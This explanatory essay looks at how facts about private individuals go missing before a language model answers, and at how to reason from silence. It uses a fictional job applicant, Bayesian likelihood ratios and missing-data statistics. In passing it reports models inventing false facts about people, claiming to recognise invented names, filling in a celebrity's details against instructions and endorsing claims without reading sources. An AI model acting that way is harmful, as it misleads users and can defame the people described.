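# When Silence Is Evidence: How Language Models Handle Missing Information About People

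## How information about a person goes missing before a model answers

Large language models are computer programs that generate text in reply to a question, and many people now use them to ask about other people, such as a job applicant or a prospective landlord. A model usually has plenty of information about a celebrity but little or none about most people. A missing fact may never have existed, may be in a closed file, or may have disappeared because somebody wanted it gone. Silence here means that a source somebody searched, or one a model learned from, does not state a fact about a person. It is hard to know when such silence carries information.

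Nora Miller, a fictional bookkeeper, is a private individual, meaning that she has no public role and few or no published sources mention her. The owner of a small firm is thinking of hiring her and asks a chatbot, "Has she ever been convicted of fraud?" No source the chatbot can reach mentions a conviction, an acquittal or even an accusation.

### From the courtroom to the chatbot

If there was a conviction, information about it had to pass through several steps to reach the owner's screen. It could be lost at any of them, either by accident or because a person or institution chose to remove it.

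| Where the fact drops out | Deliberate? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| There was no conviction | No | Nobody |
| Nobody reported or recorded the event | Sometimes | Victims, witnesses, officials |
| A court sealed the record, or nobody published it under her name | Usually | Legislatures and courts; editors |
| A crawler never copied the page, or a filter removed it from the corpus | Either | The site's owner; the model's developer |
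| The page was in the corpus, but the model did not retain the fact | Rarely | Usually nobody |
| A search missed the page, or the model did not open it | No | Nobody |
| A search engine delisted the page, or a site deleted it | Yes | The person asks; the search engine or site decides |
| The chatbot's provider blocks the answer | Yes | The provider |

The first row is probably the true one for Miller, although one in three American adults has a criminal record of some kind, according to *Clean Slate, Dirty Data* (Chien, 2025).

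Courts record convictions, so for the owner's question the second row mostly concerns what happens before a trial. For example, an employer might notice money missing and, to avoid embarrassment, tell nobody. There is then no conviction, so "no" is still the correct answer, though it might not reassure the owner. In *Who Is Missing From the Data?*, Patrick Ball, a statistician who has spent a career on records of state violence, argues that such gaps are not random and reflect fear, power, access and trust. He gives the example of South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, where leaders of the Inkatha Freedom Party discouraged their supporters from giving statements until commissioners warned that people without statements would not be eligible for compensation. The warning gave party members a new reason to report violence that had already happened, and in the last weeks they gave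 over 8,000 statements, more than a third of the eventual total.

States deliberately remove some information by sealing criminal records. By 2027, New York will have sealed the convictions of people who completed their sentences and then went three years after a misdemeanor, or eight after a felony, without a new conviction, according to the Brennan Center (2025). Chien finds that around half of US states must now suppress eligible records automatically. Davis Vanguard's *Clean Slate Initiative Drives National Push for Automated Record Sealing* counts 13 states and Washington, D.C., presumably on a narrower definition, and quotes a campaigner's figure of 56 million sealed records in Pennsylvania alone. In Minnesota, a state agency sends potentially eligible records to the courts, which have 60 days to review them and may object, according to the Minnesota Department of Public Safety. Elsewhere,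 expungement can mean that the court replaces the defendant's name with "EXPUNGED" so that a search by name finds nothing, according to the Clean Slate Initiative (2022), a campaign group. Federal convictions have no standard sealing process, the Clean Slate Initiative notes. The same fraud might therefore be hidden or remain visible depending on which court heard the case.

Miller may not have asked for any of this, because the state, not the individual, initiates automatic sealing as Chien defines it. Automatic sealing has benefited about 150,000 people in Connecticut, and Connecticut Public (2026) reports that the state has no way to notify them. A sealed record is therefore poor evidence that its subject wanted to hide something. But unlike an accidental gap, the gap left by sealing depends on the missing fact itself, since only a person with a record can have one sealed. Statisticians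 call such data missing not at random (MNAR).

A conviction can also be open to the public in the court's files but never appear online under the defendant's name. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) observes that newspapers in Germany and France tend to anonymise the people in crime stories, while those in Italy and Britain more often name them.

Suppose that a local newspaper did name Miller. A model can learn from the article only if it enters the corpus, the text a developer trains the model on. During training, software feeds the model passage after passage, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the prediction. The finished model consists of those numbers and has no archive of articles to consult.

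Crawlers collect the text, and a site's owner can ask them to skip pages by listing them in a file named robots.txt. On one popular Italian news site, Bertram and colleagues found in that file roughly 20% of the addresses that people had asked Google to delist, including some that Google had decided to keep in the public interest. They could not establish why the site listed them, but the articles disappeared from all search results. Crawlers that gather training text may also skip those pages, if their operators choose to respect the file. Developers may also filter the corpus. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested an older open model, Pythia-6.9b, on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and similar items from its training data. It reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and they urge developers to filter and anonymise aggressively. Anonymising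 would keep the story of the fraud trial but remove the name that connects it to Miller.

A model may still be unable to use text that was in its training corpus. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 or 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), after inserting template-written biographies between 0 and 256 times. At the same number of repetitions, models trained on the smaller corpus memorised more. When the biographies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the model no longer retained them by the end. A model could also memorise one fact from a biography and miss another, so it might have memorised Miller's town and employer but not the verdict. These models were small, and Wei and colleagues found that larger ones memorise after fewer repetitions, so the thresholds will not carry over to a current commercial system. Still, a single article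 in a local paper is a weak signal in any large corpus.

Retrieval can supply information that a model lacks. Software runs a search and places the text of the documents it fetches, called the retrieved results, in the model's input beside the question. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) points out that a passage can name the right people but lack the fact needed to answer the question, and that retrieval itself gives no signal of the gap. Sometimes the search finds the right page but the model never opens it. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), the open model gemma-4-31b endorsed an out-of-date claim about sports in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the relevant page in a search menu. It had opened no page in any of those 14 cases. When the same Wikipedia page was already in its input, it endorsed the claim in none of the 50 cases.

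If Miller lives in Europe, a search may also miss the newspaper article because she asked for it to be delisted. Since 2014, Europeans have been able to ask a search engine to drop pages from the results for their own name. The search engine decides whether to agree. A delisted page stays online, and a search that does not use the name can still find it. Bertram and colleagues report, from figures that end in 2019, that private individuals accounted for 84% of the web addresses in requests to Google. Google's reviewers delisted 48.2% of the pages about crime but only 19.5% of those about professional wrongdoing, which is probably the category for a bookkeeper's fraud against a client. Both categories include acquittals and exonerations, so even knowing that a page had been delisted would not establish that the person had been convicted. In one case, a businessman convicted of benefit fraud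 had 150 addresses delisted using forged proof of an acquittal, and reviewers restored them all when they discovered the forgery.

Finally, the company that runs the chatbot can train the model to decline certain questions about people, or put a filter between the model and the user that blocks answers containing a particular name.

### Silence in the corpus, in the results and in the reply

The corpus, the retrieved results, and the model's reply may each contain nothing about Miller's conviction. These gaps can occur separately, and the owner normally sees only the reply.

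In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to profile 30 consenting computer scientists from a name and an affiliation. None of the facts GPT-4o gave without web search were correct, compared with 70.6% when it could search. GPT-4o is old by now and a newer model might retain more, but these people had unusually full public records, and almost everything about them still had to come from search results rather than the training corpus.

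A silent reply is harder to interpret, because a model can decline for two reasons. In abstention, it declines because it does not know or cannot tell. In refusal, it declines because of a rule, whether or not it knows. In the same tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 70% of requests without search, none with search and extended reasoning, and all of them in its "deep research" mode, which runs a longer investigation. The scientists were the same throughout, so missing information can hardly explain the silence in deep research mode. The 70% is ambiguous because Chen and colleagues count every declined request as a refusal, and some may have been abstentions. If the chatbot replies "I can't help with that" about Miller, the owner faces the same ambiguity, and may also mistake a blanket rule about private people for a hint about Miller.

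### Inventing an answer and misreading the gap

*CLADE* (2026) states the usual standard that a reliable model should abstain when the evidence is insufficient and nothing can resolve the gap. It also cites earlier research in which models given insufficient passages often hallucinated instead, meaning they produced false statements as if they were known. GPT-4o without search gave an average of 3.7 "facts" about each scientist, all of them wrong. The harm is obvious when the invented fact is a crime, as in the complaint of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as a child murderer.

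A model may fill gaps in a text about one person with facts about a famous person of the same name. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three current models short texts about ordinary people who shared a celebrity's name, and asked for the person's occupation, age bracket and country. One text reported only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a small vegetable garden. The instructions told the models to use only the text and to answer "cannot determine" if it didn't support an answer. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation in 17% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did. Nearly all of Luna's unsupported labels (98.6%) were true of the celebrity, so they would have passed a check against an encyclopedia. Wang and Song therefore separate whether a label is true from whether the text supports it. A bonus for specific answers raised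 Luna's rate to about 29%, and a one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a famous name reduced it to zero.

The opposite error is to treat missing information as a "no". After an empty web search, "No, she has never been convicted of fraud" is as unsupported as an invented conviction, even though it sounds more cautious. The answer would be supported if she were missing from a source that lists nearly every conviction. A source's coverage is the probability that it would report a fact of a given kind if that fact were true. An open and complete court register has high coverage of convictions, while a handful of web pages about a bookkeeper has almost none. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) finds that earlier research on language models treated missing support as a reason to abstain, hedge or ask for clarification, and had not tested when absence itself justifies a "no". A model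 trained only to abstain would also be wrong if it had the complete register and still answered that it could not tell.

People can also misread the gap as a sign of guilt. An owner who knows about sealing and delisting may suspect that a blank record was scrubbed, even though most people with blank records never had anything to remove.

### Why private individuals are the hard case

Even accomplished people are often absent from a model's memory. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models, without search, one open question about each of 4,685 people, tools and other named things. They measured the share of models that gave at least one specific, correct fact not already in the question. Working researchers averaged 0.40, gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 0.12, and people credited as authors on the document OpenAI published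 with GPT-5 scored 0.09. Invented people scored 0.02 or less, as did the real bronze medallists of a 2009 Chinese informatics contest. All the real people in the study had enough of a public record for Li and Shi to write a reference answer. Miller does not have that much, so a model relying on memory alone may be unable to distinguish her from someone who does not exist.

It may have plenty about other people with the same name. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring Surnames from the 2010 Census* counts 1,161,437 Americans with the surname Miller. If half are women and one woman in a thousand is named Nora, about 580 people fit the owner's question. The problem affects some groups more than others. Ten surnames cover 14.2% of Hispanic Americans, against 4.4% of Americans who gave their race as white alone, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United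 States* (2026). A search on a name alone returns whoever appears on the most pages. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) gives the example of a question about Peter Cusack where the evidence describes both a London musician and an Australian rugby league player. Those two are easy to tell apart, but two bookkeepers named Nora Miller would be much harder to separate, and one woman's conviction could end up in an answer about the other.

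Models also report recognising people they have no information about. Wang and Song gave models made-up names, screened to exclude notable people, and told the models not to guess. Gemini 3.8 Flash still reported recognising a specific real person for 19.9% of the names, GPT-5.6 Luna for 14.5% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 5.1%.

Finally, there is seldom a published record to check an answer against. Chen and colleagues chose scientists for their main test partly because findings about them can be checked by hand against academic records. For a second study they recruited 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who had to verify the findings about themselves. The owner of the firm could also ask Miller, but Miller has a reason to answer "no" whether or not it is true, and if a court has sealed the record, the owner can no longer check her answer in the public file.

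## When silence counts as evidence: the philosophical accounts

The owner of the firm has searched for a conviction and found nothing. Anyone who took the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" literally would ignore that result. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the slogan to a dispute among geologists in the 1890s about boulders that lay far from any matching rock. Most geologists thought glaciers had carried them. Henry Howorth proposed that Danish pirates had used some of the boulders in England as anchors, and asked where the supposed glacier had left its moraine, the bank of debris that builds up at a glacier's front. Thomas Sheppard answered with the slogan and credited it to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Yet Bell himself argued from missing traces in 1897, reasoning that if the sea had once covered the land, it should have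 left marks all over the country, and geologists had found very few. Those missing marks were better evidence than the missing moraine, because one moraine is much easier to lose than every trace of a sea.

### What an empty search is worth

In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober expressed this difference by comparing two probabilities: how likely the owner would be to find nothing if Miller had a conviction, and how likely if she had none. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of the silence:

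likelihood ratio = P(silence | conviction) / P(silence | no conviction)

P stands for probability and the upright bar for "given". Silence favours "no" exactly when the ratio is below 1, that is, when silence is more probable without a conviction than with one. At 1 it favours neither answer, and above 1 it favours "yes". The ratio also measures how strong the evidence is. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) applies a form of Bayes' rule to silence, in which the odds of a conviction after the search equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio.

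Their example of a ratio of 1 is Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small for anyone on Earth to detect. Astronomers would see nothing whether or not it existed. They illustrate a ratio above 1 with someone who says nothing when a partner accuses them of an affair. A faithful person would probably deny it, so the silence is evidence of guilt, although that inference depends on the silent person's motives.

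*Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens 2008), a comment on Sober's paper, gives the short proof that the slogan is literally false. A search finds either something or nothing, so the probabilities of those two outcomes add up to 1. If a conviction makes a find more likely, it must make an empty search less likely. An owner who would hold a newspaper report of a conviction against Miller therefore has to count the lack of such a report in her favour, at least slightly. According to Brewer, Sober thinks people keep using the slogan because an empty search often makes only a tiny difference, and treating that as no difference seems harmless.

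Logic textbooks have been stricter. Since John Locke they have listed the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy, with examples such as "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't". Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, hold that the textbook examples are weak arguments and not unsound ones. Nobody objects to calling a drug safe because proper trials found no side effects, and that argument has much the same form. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, treat such an argument as a medical test that came back negative. In the owner's case the calculation is:

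P(no conviction | silence) = s(1 − p) / [s(1 − p) + (1 − c)p]

Here p is the probability of a conviction before the search, c is the search's coverage of convictions, and s is the probability that the search would return nothing if there was no conviction. The likelihood ratio of the silence is (1 − c)/s.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, adds two conditions that matter when software does the searching. First, somebody must actually look. If nobody looks for bear tracks in the snow, the chance of seeing any is about zero whether or not a bear came by, so the ratio is 1. A chatbot that answers without opening any of the pages in its search results has barely looked. Second, the reasoner must take all relevant background knowledge into account. Stephens imagines sharing a cabin with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks. Clean snow is then equally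 likely with or without a bear, so seeing it shouldn't change anyone's mind. Sealing court records and delisting search results hide evidence in the same way, and an owner who has never heard of these practices will read too much into an empty search.

The reasoning might also seem to work in the opposite direction, since the search found no report that Miller has a conviction and no report that she has none. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, discuss this problem after proving a theorem about people who look for reasons to believe a claim and find none. They assume that the person does not know how many good reasons exist. They also assume that the more reasons there are, the more probable the claim is and the less likely a search is to miss them all. Their last assumption is that if the person learned the number of reasons, the failure to find any would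 not change the claim's probability any further. Given these assumptions, finding no reason for the claim lowers its probability.

Eva and Hartmann concede that someone who ignores the missing reasons on the other side usually overlooks relevant evidence. They restrict the argument to cases where a person may properly consider only one side, as with green goblins, where the only reason to disbelieve in them is the lack of any reason to believe in them. Miller's situation is similar. Newspapers report convictions but almost never report that a bookkeeper has none, so the lack of a report that her record is clean has no value as evidence. If bookkeepers routinely posted clean-record certificates, the lack of one would count against her.

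The theorem's last assumption is less likely to hold for people than for goblins. Delisting hides an article from searches for the name without changing how many articles exist. If people with convictions ask for delisting more often than others, a failed search gives some information about Miller even to someone who knows how many articles exist. Statisticians handle this kind of dependence with selection models, which jointly describe a fact and its chance of being recorded.

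### "If that were true, I would have heard"

People rely on coverage whenever they reason, "If that were true I would have heard about it by now," which is the title of a 2011 chapter by Sanford Goldberg. Bayruns García gives an example in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*. Victoria overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She concludes that this is false, because the newspapers she relies on would have reported it.

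Goldberg gives five conditions for such a conclusion to be reliable. In Miller's case, there must be a source that reports fraud convictions, and it must reliably uncover and publish them. Enough time must have passed for a report to appear, and the owner must not have come across one. Finally, it must be true that the owner would have come across a report if there had been one. A web search can fail this last condition because of delisting, even if the local paper covers every trial.

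Knowledge requires that these conditions hold. For Victoria's belief to be justified, Goldberg instead requires that she have a sound sense of how news reaches her. If her newspapers were unable to report on wars for one hour, and she happened to think about Canada during that hour, her belief would still be justified. By this standard, a chatbot would need both its search results and a fair estimate of how well its sources cover ordinary people's convictions.

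That estimate has to be specific to the topic. Bayruns García describes Jim, a white industrial worker in 1980s Detroit, who hears that the police keep stopping black drivers without legitimate reason. Jim rejects the claim because he thinks the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. But the claim is true, and the paper covers such stops poorly. Prejudice makes reporters less likely to report them, and the way an unjust society is organised makes published stories less likely to reach people like Jim. He would have been right to trust the same paper's silence about a baseball team moving to another city. Newspapers also cover celebrities' trials more thoroughly than bookkeepers' trials. A chatbot could therefore reply "I found no record of a conviction" about both a film star and Miller, but the reply would be strong evidence of the film star's innocence and almost no evidence of Miller's.

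Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, describe the ideal case, in which, for a high proportion of claims in some domain, a person has evidence for the claim through a source if and only if the claim is true. In that case, a lack of good evidence for a claim is good evidence that the claim is false. They also agree with Axel Gelfert that information must travel beyond the source that first picks it up, for example from a reporter to a global agency and then to a national one.

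An experiment in *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) suggests that people adjust for what a source is likely to know. Students read a fictional pupil's application to study mathematics, with a reference that said only that the pupil, James, was punctual and tried to look smart. They lowered their rating of James when the reference came from his mathematics teacher, but their ratings did not reliably change when it came from a tutor who saw him once a term. Yet in both groups, almost all the students who read only this faint praise thought that a referee would be more likely to leave out James's ability if he lacked it, so the groups seem to have differed in how much weight they gave the omission.

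Historians have a stricter test. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, restates the conditions that John Lange drew in 1966 from handbooks on historical method:

1. A surviving document does not mention the event.
2. Its author intended to list every event of that kind.
3. The author could not have overlooked this one.

A court's register of convictions nearly meets all three conditions. A local newspaper fails the second because no editor sets out to report every trial. A register whose clerks remove sealed cases also fails the second, although it may look the same to the owner as a complete one.

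Lange's conditions are all or nothing, and the philosopher Timothy McGrew replaces them with probabilities. Milstead explains in *Religion and Arguments from Silence* that coverage is the product of three probabilities: that the author would notice the event, that the author would record it after noticing it, and that the record would survive and reach present-day historians. If each is 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 0.5 to 0.79. If each is 0.67, silence raises it to less than 0.6.

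Milstead extends the chain to a Victorian argument about the Gospels. Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius does not mention Papias referring to them. This argument depends on the silence of two authors, so there are six probabilities to multiply. At 0.95 each, it is about as strong as McGrew's three steps at 0.9. At 0.6 each, it is nearly worthless, because the coverage falls below 5%. A chatbot's answer about Miller depends on a similar chain, which starts with the court's decision to leave the record open and ends with the model reading the right page. The whole chain can miss most convictions even if no single step is especially unreliable.

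### When nobody knows the coverage

Strevens accepts Sober's proof but objects that the likelihood ratio often has no agreed value. Suppose an expedition looks for fossils of a form intermediate between two species and finds none. If the form never existed, the chance of finding nothing is about 1. If it did exist, the chance depends on where the animals lived, what preyed on them, how fossils formed and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Scientists disagree about each of these. They can all agree that finding nothing is evidence against the form's existence, but not on whether it probably never existed or whether nobody has looked hard enough. Unless they also agree on how strong the evidence is, Strevens argues, "agreement on the direction of confirmation is worthless". Strevens therefore takes the slogan to mean that absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence.

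This is a serious objection to relying on a web search. The chance of finding nothing if Miller has a conviction depends on the habits of one newspaper, the settings of its website and the decisions of a search engine's reviewers, so one sensible person could put it at 60% and another at 99%. The objection is weaker for a court register, because a clerk could take a thousand convictions from the court's own files, search for each one in the register and count the misses. Strevens makes an exception for cases where people have searched everywhere, and concedes that the doctrine may go "a little too far".

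Strevens also contrasts a dig that finds nothing with one that finds a fossil of the intermediate form. Such a fossil cannot turn up if the form never existed, so everybody can agree that finding one is overwhelming evidence that it did. Reports about people are less decisive, because a report that "Nora Miller" committed fraud may be about another woman of that name. Interpreting either a report or the absence of one therefore requires an estimate of how often the search goes wrong.

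Duncan doubts that the mathematics helps much, since Bayes' theorem needs numbers as inputs. Duncan thinks an argument from silence rests on the expertise of the person who makes it and on whether the audience accepts that expertise. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", Holmes infers from a dog's failure to bark that the dog knew the horse thief. Duncan points out that the dog might have been asleep, drugged or busy eating, and that the witnesses might have missed a bark. Nobody in the story raises these possibilities, because they trust Holmes's expertise. Duncan may well be right about how such arguments persuade people, but that is a reason for caution with a chatbot, whose answers can sound equally sure whether they are based on a register or on three web pages.

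Brewer objects that philosophers who follow Sober are too ready to dismiss weak silences. Geologists disagree by billions of years about when plate tectonics began. One of them, Robert Stern, argues that the present episode started late because certain rocks, such as blueschist, are missing from older strata. So much of the early record has been destroyed that nobody could confidently expect to find those rocks there. Brewer still defends treating their absence as evidence, because taking the gap seriously leads geologists to investigate whether erosion or a hotter Earth destroyed them.

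That is a good reason to investigate, but it does not settle what to conclude in the meantime. Stern also provides what Sober's account requires, arguing for instance that if traces survive from before and after a quiet period, traces from the period itself would probably have survived too. The owner could similarly check whether the local paper reported other fraud cases from the same court in the years around the supposed conviction. If it reported nearly all of them, its silence about Miller would be some evidence that there was no conviction. Until somebody has checked, a chatbot has no basis for answering "no", but it can say that it found nothing and where it looked.

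### Complete lists and open ones

Database designers face the same choice when a query returns nothing. They can treat whatever the database does not list as false, which is the closed-world assumption, or as unknown, which is the open-world assumption. Passengers apply the closed-world assumption to train timetables. In an example Hahn and colleagues take from the philosopher Douglas Walton, the timetable for the 13:00 from London to Newcastle does not mention Hatfield, so a passenger can conclude that the train does not stop there.

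The closed-world assumption treats coverage as 100%, so silence is impossible if there was a conviction, and the likelihood ratio is zero. Under the open-world assumption, silence supports no conclusion, as if the ratio were 1. Most sources lie between the two. Hahn and colleagues give the example of Smith, who hasn't told the organiser of a staff picnic that he isn't coming. The organiser can infer nothing from this if nobody has replied yet, but the more people reply, the safer it is to guess that Smith is coming, and if everybody else has replied, he probably is. In their experiment, 72 students rated arguments based on a library catalogue, a newspaper archive, a train timetable and a set of hospital notes. The students found arguments from silence more convincing for some sources than for others, but always less convincing than a positive statement that the thing existed.

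A designer can also use both assumptions in one database by adding a completeness statement, which declares that the database is complete for a particular class of facts. A program may then treat unlisted facts as false inside that class and as unknown outside it. For example, a county court might declare that its register contains every unsealed fraud conviction in the county's courts since 2005. If the register has no entry for Miller, a chatbot could properly answer that she has no unsealed fraud conviction in that county's courts since 2005.

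The owner asked whether she had *ever* been convicted of fraud, which is a much broader question. The statement doesn't cover a conviction in another county or a federal court, or one from 2003. The chatbot also has to search under the right name. If Miller changed her surname when she married, a search under her new name will miss a conviction under the old one, even if the register is complete.

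### Miller's case in numbers

Invented figures show how much these differences matter. Suppose that 1% of applicants like Miller have a fraud conviction, so that out of 10,000 applicants, 100 have one and 9,900 do not. A search of the court register finds 90% of the real convictions, but it also returns a namesake's conviction for 2% of the applicants who have none. A web search has the same rate of false hits but finds only 5% of the real convictions.

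| What the owner sees | Applicants with a conviction | Applicants without one | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (no search) | 100 | 9,900 | – | 1% |
| Nothing in the register | 10 | 9,702 | 0.10 | 0.10% |
| Nothing in the web search | 95 | 9,702 | 0.97 | 0.97% |
| Nothing in the register, after half the entries it would have shown have secretly gone | 55 | 9,702 | 0.56 | 0.56% |
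| A removal notice that appears for 5% of those with a conviction and 0.1% of the rest | 5 | about 10 | 50 | 34% |
| A removal notice that appears for everyone | 100 | 9,900 | 1 | 1% |

Finding nothing in the register reduces the probability of a conviction to about a tenth of what it was, while finding nothing in the web search leaves it almost unchanged. A chatbot that answered "no" after the web search would still be right about 99% of the time, but only because few applicants have a fraud conviction. It would have been right nearly as often without searching. A test that only counts correct answers could easily miss how little the search contributed, unless it included enough people with convictions.

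These figures also answer part of Strevens's objection. If the owner can say only that a web search would catch between 5% and 30% of convictions, the probability after an empty search is between 0.97% and 0.72%. People who disagree about the coverage can still agree that the empty search is very weak evidence.

A hit needs to be interpreted as carefully as silence. The register would return a conviction for 90 of the applicants who have one and for 198 who do not, so if Miller's name returns a hit, there is only a 31% chance that she is the person convicted. The 2% false-hit rate assumes a small county or a register that can also match dates of birth. With about 580 Nora Millers in the country, a national search by name alone would almost always find a conviction belonging to one of them.

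In the fourth row, sealing has removed half of the entries the register would otherwise have shown, and the owner cannot tell which. The number of people who have a conviction but show none rises from 10 to 55. An empty result is now more than five times as likely to belong to someone with a conviction, although the chance is still low, at 0.56%. Hidden deletion therefore protects people whose records were removed, but some of the burden falls on people who never had a record, because their clean results become less convincing.

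The register could avoid this by printing "record sealed" in place of each missing entry. An empty result without that notice would again mean a probability of about 0.1%. But if only people with convictions could have a sealed record, anyone who saw the notice beside Miller's name, and knew it was about her and not a namesake, would know that she had been convicted. The details of the case would stay hidden, but the conviction itself was what mattered most to the owner.

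The notice in the fifth row is less conclusive because it also appears for some people without convictions. They might have asked a search engine to delist a story about an acquittal, for example. Only one in a thousand people without convictions has a notice, but they are so numerous that an owner who rejected every applicant with a notice would turn away about two people without a conviction for each one with a conviction. Even so, the notice raises the probability of a conviction from 1% to 34%, slightly more than a hit in the register does.

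The effect comes entirely from the difference between the two rates. If the search engine placed the same notice above the results for every name, it would appear for 100 applicants with a conviction and 9,900 without one, and the probability that an applicant with the notice had a conviction would stay at 1%.

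## What missing-data statistics can and cannot say about a silent record

We need two rates to calculate the likelihood ratio of a silence, and the ones used for Miller's conviction were only illustrations. Statisticians face the same problem whenever people skip a survey question. Their main tools go back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin and the textbook he later wrote with Roderick Little.

Missing-data methods work on tables with a row for each person and a column for each question, where a blank cell is easy to see. Suppose a staffing agency sends a form to 1,000 bookkeepers asking whether they have ever gone bankrupt. It ends up with 600 answers on file, 60 of them "yes". It has no answer for the other 400, one of whom is Miller. The agency wants to know how many of the 1,000 have gone bankrupt, and whether Miller has.

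### Three reasons for a blank

Let Y be the true answer, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Let X be what the agency knows about everybody, such as the branch they applied to. Let R be 1 if the agency has recorded the answer and 0 if it has not. The missingness mechanism is the process that determines R. Statisticians sort these mechanisms into three types.

| Mechanism | Condition | How Miller's answer might have gone missing |
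|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random (MCAR) | The probability that R = 1 depends on neither X nor Y | A faulty scanner skipped pages, whoever had filled them in |
| Missing at random (MAR) | Given X, the probability that R = 1 does not depend on Y | Her branch was still handing out old forms, many of which lacked the question |
| Missing not at random (MNAR) | Even given X, the probability that R = 1 depends on Y | People who had gone bankrupt tended to skip the question |

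The name "missing at random" (MAR) is confusing because a MAR mechanism can be completely systematic. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (Fan, 2026) gives the example of a survey in which men withhold their weight more often than women do, but heavy men do so no more often than light men. *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (Jaeger, 2011) describes a clinic that runs a second test only on patients whose first test was positive. The first result is always on file and fully explains why the second is missing, so the second result is MAR.

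Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that authors have also used the term for two different conditions. Rubin's original condition concerns only the pattern of blanks that occurred, while most later authors require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Because of this difference, the statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Peter Diggle once disagreed about a dataset with no blanks. Heitjan called it MAR, and Diggle replied that it was not, because the chance of a blank had depended on the value. Rubin's weaker condition is enough for interpreting the blank on Miller's form, but an agency that wants a reliable rule for all its future forms needs the stronger one. MNAR often has no separate definition, and standard papers understand it simply as "not MAR", according to *Bernoulli amputation* (2024).

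Whether a gap is MAR depends on what else the agency knows. Suppose that its northern and southern branches have 500 applicants each, with these results:

| Branch | Answers on file | Of which "yes" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 200 | 40 (20%) | 300 |
| South | 400 | 20 (5%) | 100 |

If the old forms fully explain the blanks, 20% of the silent northerners and 5% of the silent southerners have gone bankrupt. That is 65 of the 400 silent people, or about 16%, compared with 10% of those who answered. A blank is therefore weak evidence of bankruptcy to someone who doesn't know the applicant's branch, but it adds nothing for someone who does.

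Bayes' rule gives the general connection between missing data and evidence:

odds(Y = 1 | X, R = 0) = odds(Y = 1 | X) × P(R = 0 | Y = 1, X) / P(R = 0 | Y = 0, X)

The last term is the likelihood ratio of the blank, calculated among people who share the same known facts X. It equals 1 exactly when the chance of a blank is the same for "yes" and "no", which is the definition of MAR for this item. So, given what the agency has observed, a blank is evidence about the missing answer exactly when MAR fails. Jaeger describes the underlying mistake as confusing the event that something happened with the event that somebody observed it, and shows that essentially the same condition makes it safe to ignore the difference when learning from incomplete data and when reasoning about a single case. A blank can also be evidence about a different question. For example, a doctor who does not order a blood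 test has probably judged that the patient is doing well.

In *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that including more variables can make MAR less plausible, although many methodologists recommend including every available one. Suppose that bankruptcy and moving abroad both lower a credit score. People who move abroad often fail to return the form, but they are no more likely than others to have gone bankrupt. A blank is then not evidence about bankruptcy. Now suppose the agency looks only at people with low scores. Moving abroad already helps explain the low scores of those who moved, so they are less likely to have gone bankrupt, and they are also more likely to have left a blank. Among people with low scores, a blank is therefore evidence that the person did not go bankrupt. In a study of changes in sexual identity among people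 in Stockholm, Mathur and colleagues conclude that the analysis should leave out income for this kind of reason. Including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero.

Their main theorem also makes MAR easier to check against common sense. The analyst draws a diagram with arrows showing what causes each variable and each blank. MAR fails if an open path still connects an item to its own blank after taking the other variables into account. The simplest such path is an arrow from bankruptcy to skipping the question. The agency can then argue about causes it knows something about, such as embarrassment and old forms, rather than about an abstract statement of independence.

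### When the agency may ignore the mechanism

The agency can sometimes estimate the bankruptcy rate without modelling why answers are missing. Statisticians then call the missingness mechanism ignorable. For Bayesian and likelihood methods, according to Seaman and colleagues, it is enough that the data are MAR and that the mechanism's parameters are distinct from those of interest, so that learning one set would not restrict the other.

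The agency's totals show why this works. Leaving the branches aside, let θ be the bankruptcy rate and φ the chance that an answer is on file, which under MAR is the same for everyone. The probability of 60 "yes" answers, 540 "no" answers and 400 blanks is proportional to:

(φθ)⁶⁰ × (φ(1 − θ))⁵⁴⁰ × (1 − φ)⁴⁰⁰ = [θ⁶⁰(1 − θ)⁵⁴⁰] × [φ⁶⁰⁰(1 − φ)⁴⁰⁰]

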